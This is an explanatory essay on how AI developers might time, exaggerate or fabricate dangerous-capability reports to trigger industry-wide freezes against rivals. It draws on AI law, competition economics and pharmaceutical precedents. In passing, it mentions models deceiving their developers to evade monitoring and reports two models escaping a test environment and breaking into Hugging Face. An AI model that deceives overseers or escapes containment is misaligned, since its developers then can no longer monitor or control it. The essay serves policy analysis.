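# Using reports of dangerous AI capabilities to freeze competitors: incentives, precedents and safeguards

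## What a threshold report is and how it could halt a whole industry

A threshold report is a statement by an AI developer that one of its models has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability set in advance. The developer may address it to a regulator, rival developers or the public. Typical thresholds concern help with making biological or chemical weapons, skill at breaking into computer networks, and the ability to escape human control. When a model reaches one, the developer or a regulator must act, for instance by adding safeguards or holding back a release.

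A trigger is a rule that turns such a report into restrictions. The triggers developers have written for themselves each bind only the developer that wrote them. A broader trigger could impose a freeze (a temporary ban on training, releasing or selling models) on every developer with a similar model. There is a reasonable safety argument for this. If one company's model can guide an untrained person through making a weapon, comparable models elsewhere probably can too, or soon will, whether or not anyone has tested them.

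The developer with the most capable model (the leader) is the most likely to reach a threshold first, and an industry-wide freeze stops the rivals that are catching up with it (the followers). A leader might therefore profit from reporting at a convenient moment, exaggerating a danger or inventing one. It might also profit from an accurate and sincere report.

### Tests, thresholds and company frameworks

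Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. The cheapest test is a set of expert questions, for example on laboratory technique. In a more demanding test, testers give the model tools and a task, such as breaking into a practice copy of a company network, and count how often it succeeds. In an uplift study, some volunteers attempt a task with the model's help and others with only ordinary reference material, and the testers compare the results. Testers also try to defeat the model's safeguards, which is known as adversarial testing.

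All of these leave room for judgement. A score depends on how many attempts the testers allowed, which tools they supplied and whether they gave hints, so a half-hearted test can miss an ability the model has. A test can also overstate an ability, because a model that does well on a practice network may fail against a real one with people defending it. Someone, often an employee of the developer, has to decide whether mixed results amount to crossing the threshold.

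Companies set out how they will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable in a safety framework. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template for one. It covers identifying and analysing risks, deciding which risks are acceptable, safeguards, security, and estimates of when the company's models will reach higher tiers of capability. The template draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site that reproduces the code, signatories commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and then deciding whether to continue developing, selling or using the model. This decision applies only to the company's own model and does not stop a competitor.

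### Coordinated pausing

The best-known design that does stop competitors comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. It has five steps:

1. Developers, or outside testers, test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model shows such a capability (in the paper's terms, it "fails" the evaluation), its developer stops training and releasing it, limits who can use models like it and puts off research along the same lines.
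3. The other developers receive notice of the finding, and they pause similar work too.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and developers put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they meet adequate safety thresholds.

At step 3, one lab's finding binds another. How it binds depends on which of four versions is in place. In the voluntary version, developers make no formal commitment, and one that ignores another's notice risks only public disapproval. Under a pausing agreement, developers contract with one another to pause, though antitrust law may prevent this. In the shared-auditor version, all developers hire the same outside auditor to test their models, and the auditor can require a pause. In the last version, legislation requires both testing and pausing. Alaga and Schuett prefer the shared-auditor and legislative versions because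 they consider them more effective.

A follower also has the least say in these versions. If it doubts the finding, it can carry on under the voluntary scheme but not under a statute, so a report is a more valuable weapon under a stronger scheme. The shared auditor offers some protection because the leader no longer assesses its own work, but only while there is one auditor. Auditing is profitable, and if several firms compete for clients, a developer can choose a sympathetic one. An auditor that halts a company's work can also expect a lawsuit over the lost profits, which may make it reluctant to halt anyone.

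Who must stop work also depends on how the scheme measures whether two models are "similar". A narrow measure might cover only near-copies of the tested model, while a broad one, such as the amount of computing power used in training, would halt all the leading developers because of a test on one model.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Three American states and the EU have passed laws that require large developers to publish or report information about dangerous capabilities. The state laws are similar, and all three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

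California's law, SB 53, was the model for much of the rest. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework describing its capability thresholds. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Roughly every three months, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

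Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model. The fourth is a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates materially higher catastrophic risk. So a laboratory result showing that a model could help build a weapon is not, by itself, an incident. The developer would disclose it to the state in the next summary on internal use, or to the public when it releases the model. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the act also does not require companies to tell the Office of Emergency Services of a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk.

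New York and Illinois follow the same plan with shorter deadlines. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois has the same deadline and also requires yearly independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

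| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
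| Does one developer's report freeze its rivals? | No | No | No | No, though the Commission can act against each model |

A report by one developer does not restrict another in any of the three states. Californian officials review incident reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and New York's office has similar discretion. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but that restriction depends on the developer's own filing. Members of the public can also file incident reports, so a company's staff could report a competitor. The Californian office may review such a report but does not have to, and a review does not trigger any restriction.

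The California and New York acts prohibit a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statements were in good faith and reasonable. As worded, this covers exaggerating a danger as well as playing one down. But it applies only to what a developer says about its own models and its management of their risks, so it does not cover a leading developer's claim that "our rivals' models are surely just as dangerous".

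EU law comes closer to allowing a freeze. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires companies whose models pose "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable models) to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can then act in stages.

- Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, a panel of scientific experts may send a reasoned alert to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk.
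- The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, with access to source code if necessary.
- The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes the fines that back these powers.

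Article 93 matters to anyone drafting a trigger because it sets fewer conditions for withdrawing a model than for reducing its risks. The Commission may request measures to reduce a risk only where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A request to withdraw a model need only meet the general condition that it be "necessary and appropriate", so as written it does not have to wait for an evaluation. A withdrawal removes the model from the European market but does not stop training.

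A leader's report could still hurt a follower in Europe indirectly. The scientific panel might read it, suspect that the follower's model has the same ability and send an alert. The leader could also complain about the follower directly, since any person or company may report a suspected breach to the AI Office, as Gao (高, 2026) notes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Either way, the leader's report is evidence with no automatic effect, and the Commission has to examine the follower's model and decide about it separately. The powers are very new. The lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began.

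### Three kinds of strategic report

Suppose a legislature goes further than any of these laws and freezes all models above a certain size for six months as soon as one developer files a threshold report. Alder and Birch are invented companies. Alder is the leader, and Birch is a follower that plans to launch an equally capable model in May. Alder could use the rule against Birch in three ways.

A company could also time its report of a true finding to hurt a competitor. For example, careful testing at Alder might establish in February that its model can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. Alder could wait to report this until May, nine days before Birch's launch. By then it would have finished its own training run and signed its customers to year-long contracts. The report would be accurate, but for three months nobody outside Alder would have known of the danger.

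Alder could exaggerate. Its model might break into 3 of 20 practice networks after staff switched off the intrusion alarms and gave it hints. Alder could then report that the model "can compromise corporate networks without human help" and leave out the alarms and the hints. Because the claim is based on a real result, it is harder to condemn than an outright lie and, I would guess from the incentives alone, more tempting.

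Or it could lie. Alder's engineers write the attack code themselves and enter it in the test logs as the model's work.

The exaggerated report and the false one are both overstated, meaning that they claim more danger or more certainty than the evidence supports. An outside tester with access to the model has a good chance of exposing either by repeating the test. Repeating the test would not expose the timed report, because its result is sound. Only dated records, such as test logs and internal messages, would show that Alder knew in February.

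An official still cannot tell a company's motive from its report. The chemist who ran the nerve-agent test may be badly frightened, with good reason, while a colleague in sales is pleased by the same result. A developer may also report on weak evidence because it would rather raise a false alarm than warn of a real danger too late. If the developer states plainly how weak the evidence is, its report is not overstated, even if the danger turns out not to exist.

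### The finding that never arrives

A developer can also do the reverse and hide what it has found. If a report freezes the reporter's own model along with everyone else's, silence may be worth a lot of money, especially to a developer that is behind its rivals and about to launch. The company can stay silent without lying by skipping the test, running it with little effort, or calling the result inconclusive. It can also rewrite its threshold. California allows a developer to change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

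One remedy is for employees to report dangers themselves. SB 53 protects staff who handle safety incidents from retaliation if they disclose a serious danger to the authorities, but outside evaluation providers get no such protection, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Officials may still learn of a danger late. In July 2026, shortly before EU enforcement began, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

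Under current law, developers seem more likely to hide a dangerous capability than to overstate one, because a report cannot by itself freeze a rival and can bring the reporter unwelcome attention. An industry-wide trigger would change those incentives for the leading developer, but perhaps not for anyone else. It would also complicate the remedies, since a heavy penalty for overstatement would deter some honest testers from reporting results they are unsure of.

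Officials face this problem both when they draft a trigger and when they judge a report. When drafting, they cannot know which company will be ahead when a report arrives, but they can choose who must check a finding and whose work stops in the meantime. Officials judging a report have to apply the existing rule, usually with little time and with most of the evidence held by the developer that filed the report. It helps to ask when the developer first saw the result, under what conditions the model produced it, and what the developer will keep selling while its rivals wait.

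## Working out whether the reporting lab gains from a freeze

A freeze stops the leader's training along with everyone else's, so causing one is not automatically profitable. Economists' theory of "raising rivals' costs" offers a way to work out when it would be. The theory describes how a company can gain by making its competitors' business slower or more expensive, even at some cost to itself.

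### Why a company might welcome a rule that costs it money

The theory grew out of a dispute in American coal mining. In the *Pennington* case, which reached the Supreme Court in 1965, large coal producers were accused of encouraging the miners' union to push up wages across the industry. The economist Oliver Williamson explained in 1968 why an employer might want this, and *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) takes up his explanation. Higher wages hurt the small mines more because they relied mostly on labour, while the large mines relied mostly on machinery.

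A wage rise could make the big mines more profitable, as an invented example shows. Suppose a big, mechanised mine needs one hour of labour for each ton of coal and a small, hand-worked mine needs three. A wage rise of $1 an hour then adds $1 a ton to the mechanised mine's costs and $3 to the hand-worked mine's. The small mines dig less, coal becomes scarcer and the price rises by, say, $2 a ton. The mechanised mine now makes $1 more on every ton, while the hand-worked mine makes $1 less.

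Salop and Scheffman turned this idea into a general condition. Their model has one dominant company and a fringe of competitors, each too small to affect the market price. If the dominant company keeps its output the same, it gains from a rule whenever

Δp > ΔAC

where Δp is the rise in the market price that the rule causes and ΔAC is the rise in the dominant company's own average cost. This follows from the definition of profit, which is (p − AC) × x for a company that sells x units. With x fixed, profit goes up if the price rises by more than the average cost. The company can usually do better still by adjusting its output, for instance by taking over sales that its rivals have given up.

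How far the price rises depends on the market. Salop and Scheffman (1986) wrote the condition in terms of supply and demand in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, a working paper that a journal published the following year:

Sᵣ / (Dₚ − Sₚ) > Cᵣ / x

Here r is the strictness of the rule, S is the amount the fringe supplies, D is the amount customers buy and C is the dominant company's total cost. Subscripts show which variable is changing, so Sᵣ is the change in the fringe's supply when the rule becomes slightly stricter, and Dₚ is the change in demand when the price rises slightly. The left side is the price rise from a small tightening of the rule, and the right side is the rise in the dominant company's average cost. The left side is positive because Sᵣ and Dₚ − Sₚ are both negative. The condition is easiest to meet when the rule cuts the fringe's supply sharply but costs the dominant company little,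 and when neither customers nor the surviving competitors respond much to a higher price.

A leading AI developer might never raise its price. It would more likely gain by keeping or winning customers because nobody else has a model as good. The question is still whether the extra income from staying ahead exceeds what the freeze costs the leader.

Salop and Scheffman contrast raising rivals' costs with a price war, in which a company sells cheaply until its rivals give up. A large company that starts a price war loses money faster than its smaller rivals and can only hope to recover the losses later. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable even if every rival stays in business, and it may cost the company very little. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard that the dominant company already meets.

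In the 1986 model, a rule can also raise the profits of the followers, or "fringe", if the price rises enough. Salop and Scheffman say that such conduct might be better described as collusive than predatory. A training freeze would spare every developer the cost of training for a few months, so a follower short of money might welcome it. An official should not treat the followers' agreement as proof that a freeze is harmless, because customers may be paying higher prices as a result.

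The theory also works poorly as a test of guilt. Scheffman concluded in *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs* that economists had failed to convince lawyers and judges that they could tell normal competition from excessive competition. The theory is more useful for estimating in advance who would gain from a rule, which someone drafting a trigger needs to know.

### A worked example

This example uses new, illustrative numbers for Alder and Birch, the invented leader and follower. Alder earns $400 million a month while it has the best model and $200 million a month once Birch has matched it. Birch needs 6 months of training to catch up.

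Without a freeze, Alder spends half of the coming year in front and half of it level with Birch:

6 × 4 + 6 × 2 = 36

Now suppose Alder files a threshold report, and the regulator bans all training for 6 months but leaves current models on sale. Birch makes no progress during the ban, so Alder stays in front all year. The ban also costs Alder 5 in lost progress of its own, such as a delayed product:

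12 × 4 − 5 = 43

Alder gains 7, or $700 million, from the freeze. Before any penalty, it would earn the same 43 whether the danger was real, exaggerated or invented.

Suppose instead that Alder must also withdraw the reported model during the freeze. It falls back on an older model and earns 2 a month until the freeze ends. Birch still needs 6 months after that, so Alder then has its time in front:

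6 × 2 + 6 × 4 − 5 = 31

Alder is now 5 worse off than if it had kept quiet. In general, for a leader that earns *a* a month in front and *m* a month once matched:

gain from reporting = (a − m) × extra months in front − lost progress − income lost through withdrawal

Alder's net gain is 2 × 6 − 5 − 0 = 7 if current models stay on sale, and 2 × 6 − 5 − 12 = −5 if it has to withdraw its model. So if current models stay on sale, Alder profits from the freeze as long as its lost progress costs less than 12. If it has to withdraw its model, it profits only if it can still earn more than about 2.8 a month. For example, if its older model were nearly as good and earned 3 a month, the withdrawal would not remove the incentive.

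The table shows Alder's income over 12 months, changing one assumption at a time. Unless otherwise noted, Birch is 6 months behind and the freeze lasts 6 months. Lost progress is proportional to the length of the freeze, so it is 2.5 for 3 months and 10 for a year.

| Situation | No freeze | Freeze, models stay on sale | Freeze, Alder's model withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 36 | 43 | 31 |
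| Birch is 1 month behind | 26 | 33 | 21 |
| Birch is 9 months behind | 42 | 43 | 31 |
| Birch is 12 months behind | 48 | 43 | 31 |
| Freeze lasts 3 months | 36 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Freeze lasts 12 months | 36 | 38 | 14 |
| An unfrozen rival is 9 months behind | 36 | 37 | 25 |
| An unfrozen rival is 6 months behind | 36 | 31 | 19 |

If models stay on sale, Alder gains 7 whether Birch is 1 month behind or 6, but with the shorter lead the money starts to arrive in the second month instead of the seventh and is a bigger share of Alder's income. With a 9-month lead, the gain within the year shrinks to 1. With a 12-month lead, Alder loses 5 in the first year, because Birch would not have caught up by then anyway, but gains the same 7 over two years. Most companies prefer money now to money later, so a freeze is most attractive to a leader whose rival is about to catch up. However, a follower that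 close may have finished training already, in which case a ban on training would not delay it and Alder would need a ban on releases.

Each additional month of freeze is worth 2 to Alder and costs it about 0.8. The 12-month freeze looks unattractive in the table only because much of the extra lead falls in the second year. Over two years it would bring Alder 14. But I doubt the costs would grow in a straight line. After several months without a training run, researchers may leave and customers may start to wonder when the next model is coming, so a long freeze is probably riskier for the leader than calculated here.

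The unfrozen rival is a developer that the freeze cannot reach, perhaps because it trains in another country. If it too is 6 months behind, it matches Alder on schedule, and Alder has lost 5 and gained nothing. Alder breaks even only if this rival is at least 8½ months behind. The real threshold is higher, because a rival catches up sooner with a leader that has stopped advancing, and may overtake it. A leader with a close competitor abroad therefore has much less reason to want a domestic freeze, unless its government also keeps the foreign model out of the home market.

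The example also assumes that Birch makes no progress during the freeze, but it could spend the time cleaning data, designing its next model or building data centres. If this work let Birch close the gap at half its usual speed, it would catch up with Alder in month 9, and Alder's gain would fall from 7 to 1. Alder could use the time in the same way, which would reduce its lost progress.

An official can roughly estimate most of these terms for a real report. The drop in the leader's prices and sales the last time a rival matched it gives an idea of *a* and *m*. The follower's record of matching earlier models suggests how long it needs. Sales figures for each model show what a withdrawal would cost. Lost progress is the hardest to check because the leader supplies the estimate and has a reason to inflate it if it wants to appear to be making a sacrifice. The leader's budget and its training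 schedule from before the report would help.

All of these values are uncertain, so it helps to repeat the calculation with higher and lower ones. For example, if being matched cut Alder's income only to 3 a month instead of 2, the gain from the original freeze would be 1. The calculation also counts only monthly income, but a developer about to raise money from investors may value its lead for reasons that do not yet show up in sales.

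### The cotton dust standard

There has been no industry-wide AI freeze to measure, but economists have studied who gained from other rules. One of the most disputed cases is the American limit on cotton dust in textile mills. Cotton dust causes byssinosis, an airway disease that resembles asthma. *Lung Disease in Textile Workers* (Christiani, 2021) gives an estimate that 20% of American cotton workers had it in the early 1970s. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tightened the limit in 1978. The textile manufacturers' association fought the new standard up to the Supreme Court, where it lost in 1981.

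Two groups of researchers ran event studies on share prices to find out how investors expected the standard to affect profits. In an event study, researchers estimate how a company's shares would have moved with the market as a whole, then treat any difference around the time of the news as the effect of the news.

Maloney and McCormick's *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation* (1982) found that textile companies gained from the OSHA cotton dust standard. According to Feroz, Haag and Raab's *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation*, the study looked at 1980, the year the standard took effect, and followed the monthly returns of 14 textile companies over twelve months. Returns were higher than normal for makers of both cotton and synthetic fibres, so investors seemed to expect prices to rise by more than these companies' costs.

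Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*. They studied how daily share prices responded to 17 events in the making of the standard. No single event moved the shares by a statistically significant amount. Taking the events together, they concluded that investors expected the standard either to hurt the industry or to make no difference. Their best estimate was that cotton companies lost about 23% of their market value, and they found no advantage for larger companies.

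The later study is more convincing because it uses daily prices around 17 events, although its result is still imprecise. The earlier study used monthly returns for 14 textile companies over twelve months, which cannot separate the effect of the dust standard from that of other news. Imports may explain why the industry could not profit. As Feroz and colleagues note, Hughes and colleagues argued that foreign suppliers could easily expand their sales, which would have kept American prices from rising much and left American mills with the costs. Foreign mills had the same effect as the unfrozen rival in the worked example.

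Feroz and colleagues measured how efficiently textile and clothing companies turned their assets and spending into revenue in each year from 1974 to 1991. Companies that survived the whole period became more efficient after 1981, and large companies scored better than small ones. Among textile mills, the number of large companies in their data fell by 24% and the number of small ones by 43%, but in clothing the falls were almost equal, at 48% and 46%. They had no comparison group of similar companies that the standard didn't cover, and growing imports could have driven small mills out of business even without the OSHA standard.

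The large companies' attitude may also have changed over time. Viscusi (1985), in *Cotton dust regulation*, found that the standard improved workers' health at a cost that was high but much lower than expected, and that large companies had come to have a stake in keeping it. A company that has already bought the equipment has little to gain from letting a competitor do without it. So if a developer opposes a trigger while the legislature is drafting it, that is weak evidence that the developer would not profit from it later.

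### Workplace and environmental rules across industries

*Predation through Regulation* (Bartel and Thomas 1985, published as a journal article in 1987) examines American manufacturing as a whole and distinguishes two ways a rule can favour some companies over others. The first is unequal cost. A large plant can spread the price of a filter or a safety officer over more output, so the same rule costs it less per unit. The second is unequal enforcement, where inspectors visit some companies more than others or the rule itself is stricter for some. Bartel and Thomas had found that OSHA inspected small and non-union companies more intensively per worker, although the difference by size had almost disappeared by 1978.

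They then compared wages and profits across manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978, using about 600 yearly observations. They measured workplace regulation by the fines OSHA imposed on each industry, and environmental regulation by what the industry spent on controlling pollution. They tested whether these burdens had different effects in industries with larger plants, more union members or more workers in the northern states.

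The study found that regulation lowered wages in industries made up mostly of small, non-union companies in the South and West, and raised them in industries with many large, unionised companies in the North. Going from the least to the most northern industry added 5.4% to wages and 8.7% to the return on assets, the study's measure of profit. Going from the least to the most unionised industry added 12.8% to the return on assets.

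The effect of size on profit, the result that matters most for AI, was much weaker. In the first version of the calculation, it was too small to distinguish from chance. In the second, it was barely detectable and shrank as plant size increased. With union membership and location at their averages, the estimated effect of regulation on profit was negative at every plant size Bartel and Thomas tabulated. They suspect that workers received much of the gain as higher pay, and they warn that their profit data were poor. They also used industry averages, so they could not show that any particular company gained.

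Taken at face value, the study suggests that rules often hurt some competitors much more than others, but that being large is not enough for a company to profit from a rule. It helps a good deal if the rule is more lenient toward existing businesses. Under the environmental rules that Bartel and Thomas describe, new plants had to meet tighter standards than old ones. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *An Introduction to the Effect of Regulation on Employment and Wages* describes exempting existing companies from a new rule, known as grandfathering, as a barrier to entry. A training freeze that leaves current models on sale has much the same effect, since the leader's best model is already on the market and the follower's is unfinished.

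### The GDPR and Google

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a more recent case with much better data. It restricts how companies collect and share personal data. Most websites use outside vendors for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, and many of these vendors collect data about visitors. The GDPR gave websites a reason to use fewer vendors.

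In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied which vendors websites kept under the GDPR. They scanned more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly during 2018, connecting through France so that each site treated them as European visitors. One week after the law took effect, the sites were using 15% fewer vendors. To see whether large vendors had gained market share, they used a standard index of market concentration, which adds up the squares of all the companies' percentage shares and runs from almost 0 to 10,000 for a monopoly. The index rose from 146 to 171, or about 17%, and by 25% in advertising.

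Much of the rise was due to Google and Facebook. When a website that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competing one dropped one of them, it kept Google's in 98.9% of cases. Website owners may have thought that big vendors offered better products or were more likely to comply with the law.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*. They followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law to six months after it. Every vendor lost business, but Google lost relatively less, so its share rose. Less popular websites made larger cuts, which a study of top sites would miss.

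These studies are good evidence that a rule can hurt small competitors more than a large one, but weaker evidence that the large one gains, as the theory requires. Google's share grew, but the market shrank, and neither study measured prices or profits. In the worked example, Alder also keeps its share during a freeze, but it becomes richer because of the income that share brings.

How long the effect lasted is also disputed. Johnson and colleagues found that overall concentration had returned to its old level by the end of 2018, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. They point out that regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have become less careful about complying. But they had no clean comparison group, and vendor use had been growing for years before the law, so the return to the old level does not show what would have happened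 without the GDPR.

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) did have a comparison group, made up of websites that were not subject to the law. It covered 294 websites in all, from May 2017 to December 2019. Tracking increased in both groups, but websites subject to the GDPR had about four fewer trackers each, or 15% fewer, than they would have had without it. So part of the effect seems to have lasted well beyond 2018. But the study found only a limited effect on advertising trackers, where Johnson and colleagues had found the biggest and most lasting fall.

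The effect on phone apps may have been different. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large change in the distribution of trackers among apps in the British version of Google's app store. A systematic review, *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), concludes that large technology companies gained share while small ones lost ground. But it bases this conclusion on the work of Johnson and Peukert and their colleagues, so it should not count as a third piece of evidence.

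Whether the advantage lasts for years matters less for a freeze, because a few months may be enough for the leader as long as the regulator enforces the ban.

### Can a company steer the rule it invites?

A serious objection to applying the theory to threshold reports is that a company asking for regulation does not get to write it. In the main version of Salop and Scheffman's 1986 model, the dominant company has complete control over the rule, including how strict it is. An AI developer that files a report has nothing like this power. The regulator might withdraw the developer's best model, extend the freeze or do nothing, so a cautious company might decide that it is safer not to attract attention.

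The cotton dust case gives this objection some support, since the industry fought the standard and probably lost money from it. The studies above measure who gained from a rule, and none shows that a company brought one about to hurt its rivals. Finding out whether companies have campaigned for rules for that reason would require studying the history of individual industries.

But a company can profit without complete control over the regulatory process. Salop and Scheffman mention in a footnote that partial control may be enough, and with Warren Schwartz they built a separate model of who gets to control the process. In the worked example, suppose Alder expects one of two outcomes from its report. Either the regulator leaves current models on sale and Alder gains 7, or it withdraws Alder's model and Alder loses 5. On average, Alder profits if the chance of the first outcome is better than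 5 in 12, or about 42%. A company could easily have a chance that good, especially if it can lobby and the regulator relies on its experts.

The odds Alder needs rise quickly as the bad outcome gets worse. If the bad outcome is a 12-month freeze with its model off the market throughout, Alder's income falls from 36 to 14, a loss of 22, and it would need about a 76% chance of the favourable outcome. A real company would probably want better odds, because a loss of $2.2 billion could be hard to survive.

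A company may also gain from a rule it did nothing to bring about. Google's market share rose under an EU law passed to protect privacy. The large, unionised manufacturers in Bartel and Thomas's study would have had an advantage even if inspectors had treated everyone equally, because complying cost them less. A leading lab could likewise gain from a freeze it did not design, if almost any freeze would hurt its followers more.

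The objection is therefore strong where a regulator decides case by case how to respond to a report, because the leader can't be sure what will follow. It is much weaker where a report triggers a freeze automatically, because the legislature has already settled the outcome and the leader can work out in advance whether it would gain. Keeping the response unpredictable would make that harder to work out, but it would also give honest developers another reason not to report.

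## Recognising the pattern in past safety campaigns

The economic studies show who gained from a rule, but not what the companies involved knew or wanted, which lawsuits and regulators' files sometimes show. The following five cases concern three medicines, a boiler part and a type of electrical pipe. In each case, an established company or its allies argued that a cheaper or newer product was dangerous, and someone else had to decide whether to believe them.

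### Suboxone

Suboxone is a medicine for opioid addiction. It contains buprenorphine, an opioid that eases withdrawal, and naloxone, which triggers withdrawal if someone crushes and injects the drug. Reckitt Benckiser Pharmaceuticals, later renamed Indivior, won approval to sell it as a tablet in the United States in 2002. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expected the product to lose money, so it protected Suboxone from generic copies for seven years. By 2009, when the protection ended, annual sales exceeded $700 million, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) filed by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law.

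In its 2011 annual report, quoted in Public Citizen's *Novel Tactics Impede Generic Competition to Suboxone Tablets* (2013), Reckitt warned that it might lose up to 80% of its revenue and profit from Suboxone tablets within a year of generics arriving. Based on 2009 figures, that would be about $560 million in annual sales.

Reckitt had also already launched a replacement for the tablets. This was a Suboxone film that dissolves under the tongue, introduced in 2010 with a patent lasting until 2022. American pharmacists can generally swap a branded medicine for a generic only if both come in the same form, so they could not fill a prescription for film with a generic tablet. Generic makers therefore largely lost the chance to sell to patients who moved to the film before the generics arrived. Reckitt raised the price of its tablets above that of the film, although the film cost more to make.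 It also told doctors that the film was safer around children because each dose came in its own sealed pouch.

The FDA had already rejected that claim and told the company that the film might be worse, since a child can spit out a tablet but not a film. Some of Reckitt's own staff agreed. *antitrust claim against suboxone* (Tushnet, 2022), a law professor's summary of a court ruling, quotes a senior brand manager who warned colleagues that they could "under no circumstances" call the film safer for children.

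On 25 September 2012, Reckitt announced that it would stop selling the tablets for safety reasons. The same day, it petitioned the FDA to refuse any generic tablet that did not come in child-resistant, single-dose packaging with an educational campaign for parents. It cited a study it had commissioned from a poison centre in Colorado, in which children were eight times less likely to swallow the film than the tablets. But the study compared film in single pouches with tablets in bottles of up to 30, and the centre's director thought that the packaging explained most of the difference. Reckitt already sold tablets in single-dose blister packs in Canada and Britain, but said that American approval for the same packs would have taken too long and that the tablets had technical problems in that packaging. Reckitt kept selling bottled tablets in the United States until March 2013, almost six months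 after the announcement.

The FDA refused the petition on 22 February 2013 and approved two generic tablets the same day. Reckitt Benckiser Pharmaceuticals (2013) said that it was disappointed, and acknowledged that the agency had found existing labels and safety programmes sufficient. The FDA cannot approve copies of a medicine if it finds that the original was withdrawn for safety reasons, so Reckitt's stated reason for leaving the market could have closed it to everyone else. In June, the FDA's *Determination That SUBOXONE (Buprenorphine Hydrochloride and Naloxone Hydrochloride) Sublingual Tablets* (2013) found that the tablets had not been withdrawn for reasons of safety or effectiveness, and the generics stayed on the market.

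By then, however, doctors were writing 85% of Suboxone prescriptions for the film, and Reckitt had largely persuaded everyone but the regulator. In October 2012 the company sent the Massachusetts Medicaid programme, which pays for poor patients' care, false data indicating that the film had the lowest rate of accidental exposure among children of any buprenorphine medicine in the state. Two months later, the Massachusetts Office of Medicaid's *Suboxone Film and Unintentional Pediatric Exposures* (2012) told prescribers that studies had found a greater risk from the tablets, citing the company's press releases and the poison centre's data.

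The company faced the legal consequences much later. Its former parent agreed to a $1.4 billion settlement in 2019. In 2020 a subsidiary, Indivior Solutions, pleaded guilty to a felony over the false data sent to Massachusetts, and the Indivior companies agreed to pay $600 million. Reuters' *Indivior to pay $385 million to end final Suboxone monopoly lawsuits* reports three more settlements in 2023, with states, health plans and wholesalers, worth $517.5 million together. The settlements total more than $2.5 billion, but not all of it was for safety claims. The Department of Justice's *Indivior Solutions Pleads Guilty To Felony Charge* also describes allegations that the company promoted the drug to doctors who prescribed it carelessly. The government's claim that the petition to the FDA was dishonest remained an allegation.

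The tablets did endanger children. Even Public Citizen, a consumer group very critical of Reckitt, accepted that accidental exposure had been rising for years. Better packaging would probably have helped, but the evidence did not support taking the tablets off the market.

### OxyContin

The OxyContin case looks similar, but the FDA decided it the other way. OxyContin is a painkiller that releases the opioid oxycodone slowly over about twelve hours. People could misuse the original tablet by crushing it, which released the whole dose at once, and then snorting or injecting the powder. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a tablet that is much harder to crush or dissolve. Generic companies wanted to copy the original, whose main patent was due to expire on 16 April 2013.

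Purdue stood to lose much of its sales of a product that brought in more than $2 billion a year, so it asked the FDA to rule that it had withdrawn the original version for safety reasons. Purdue (2012) proposed that the FDA should need to find only that the company had *intended* the replacement to have a better balance of risks and benefits, and had withdrawn the original for that reason. Under such a test, almost any manufacturer with a new version of a product could block copies of the old one by describing its own intentions.

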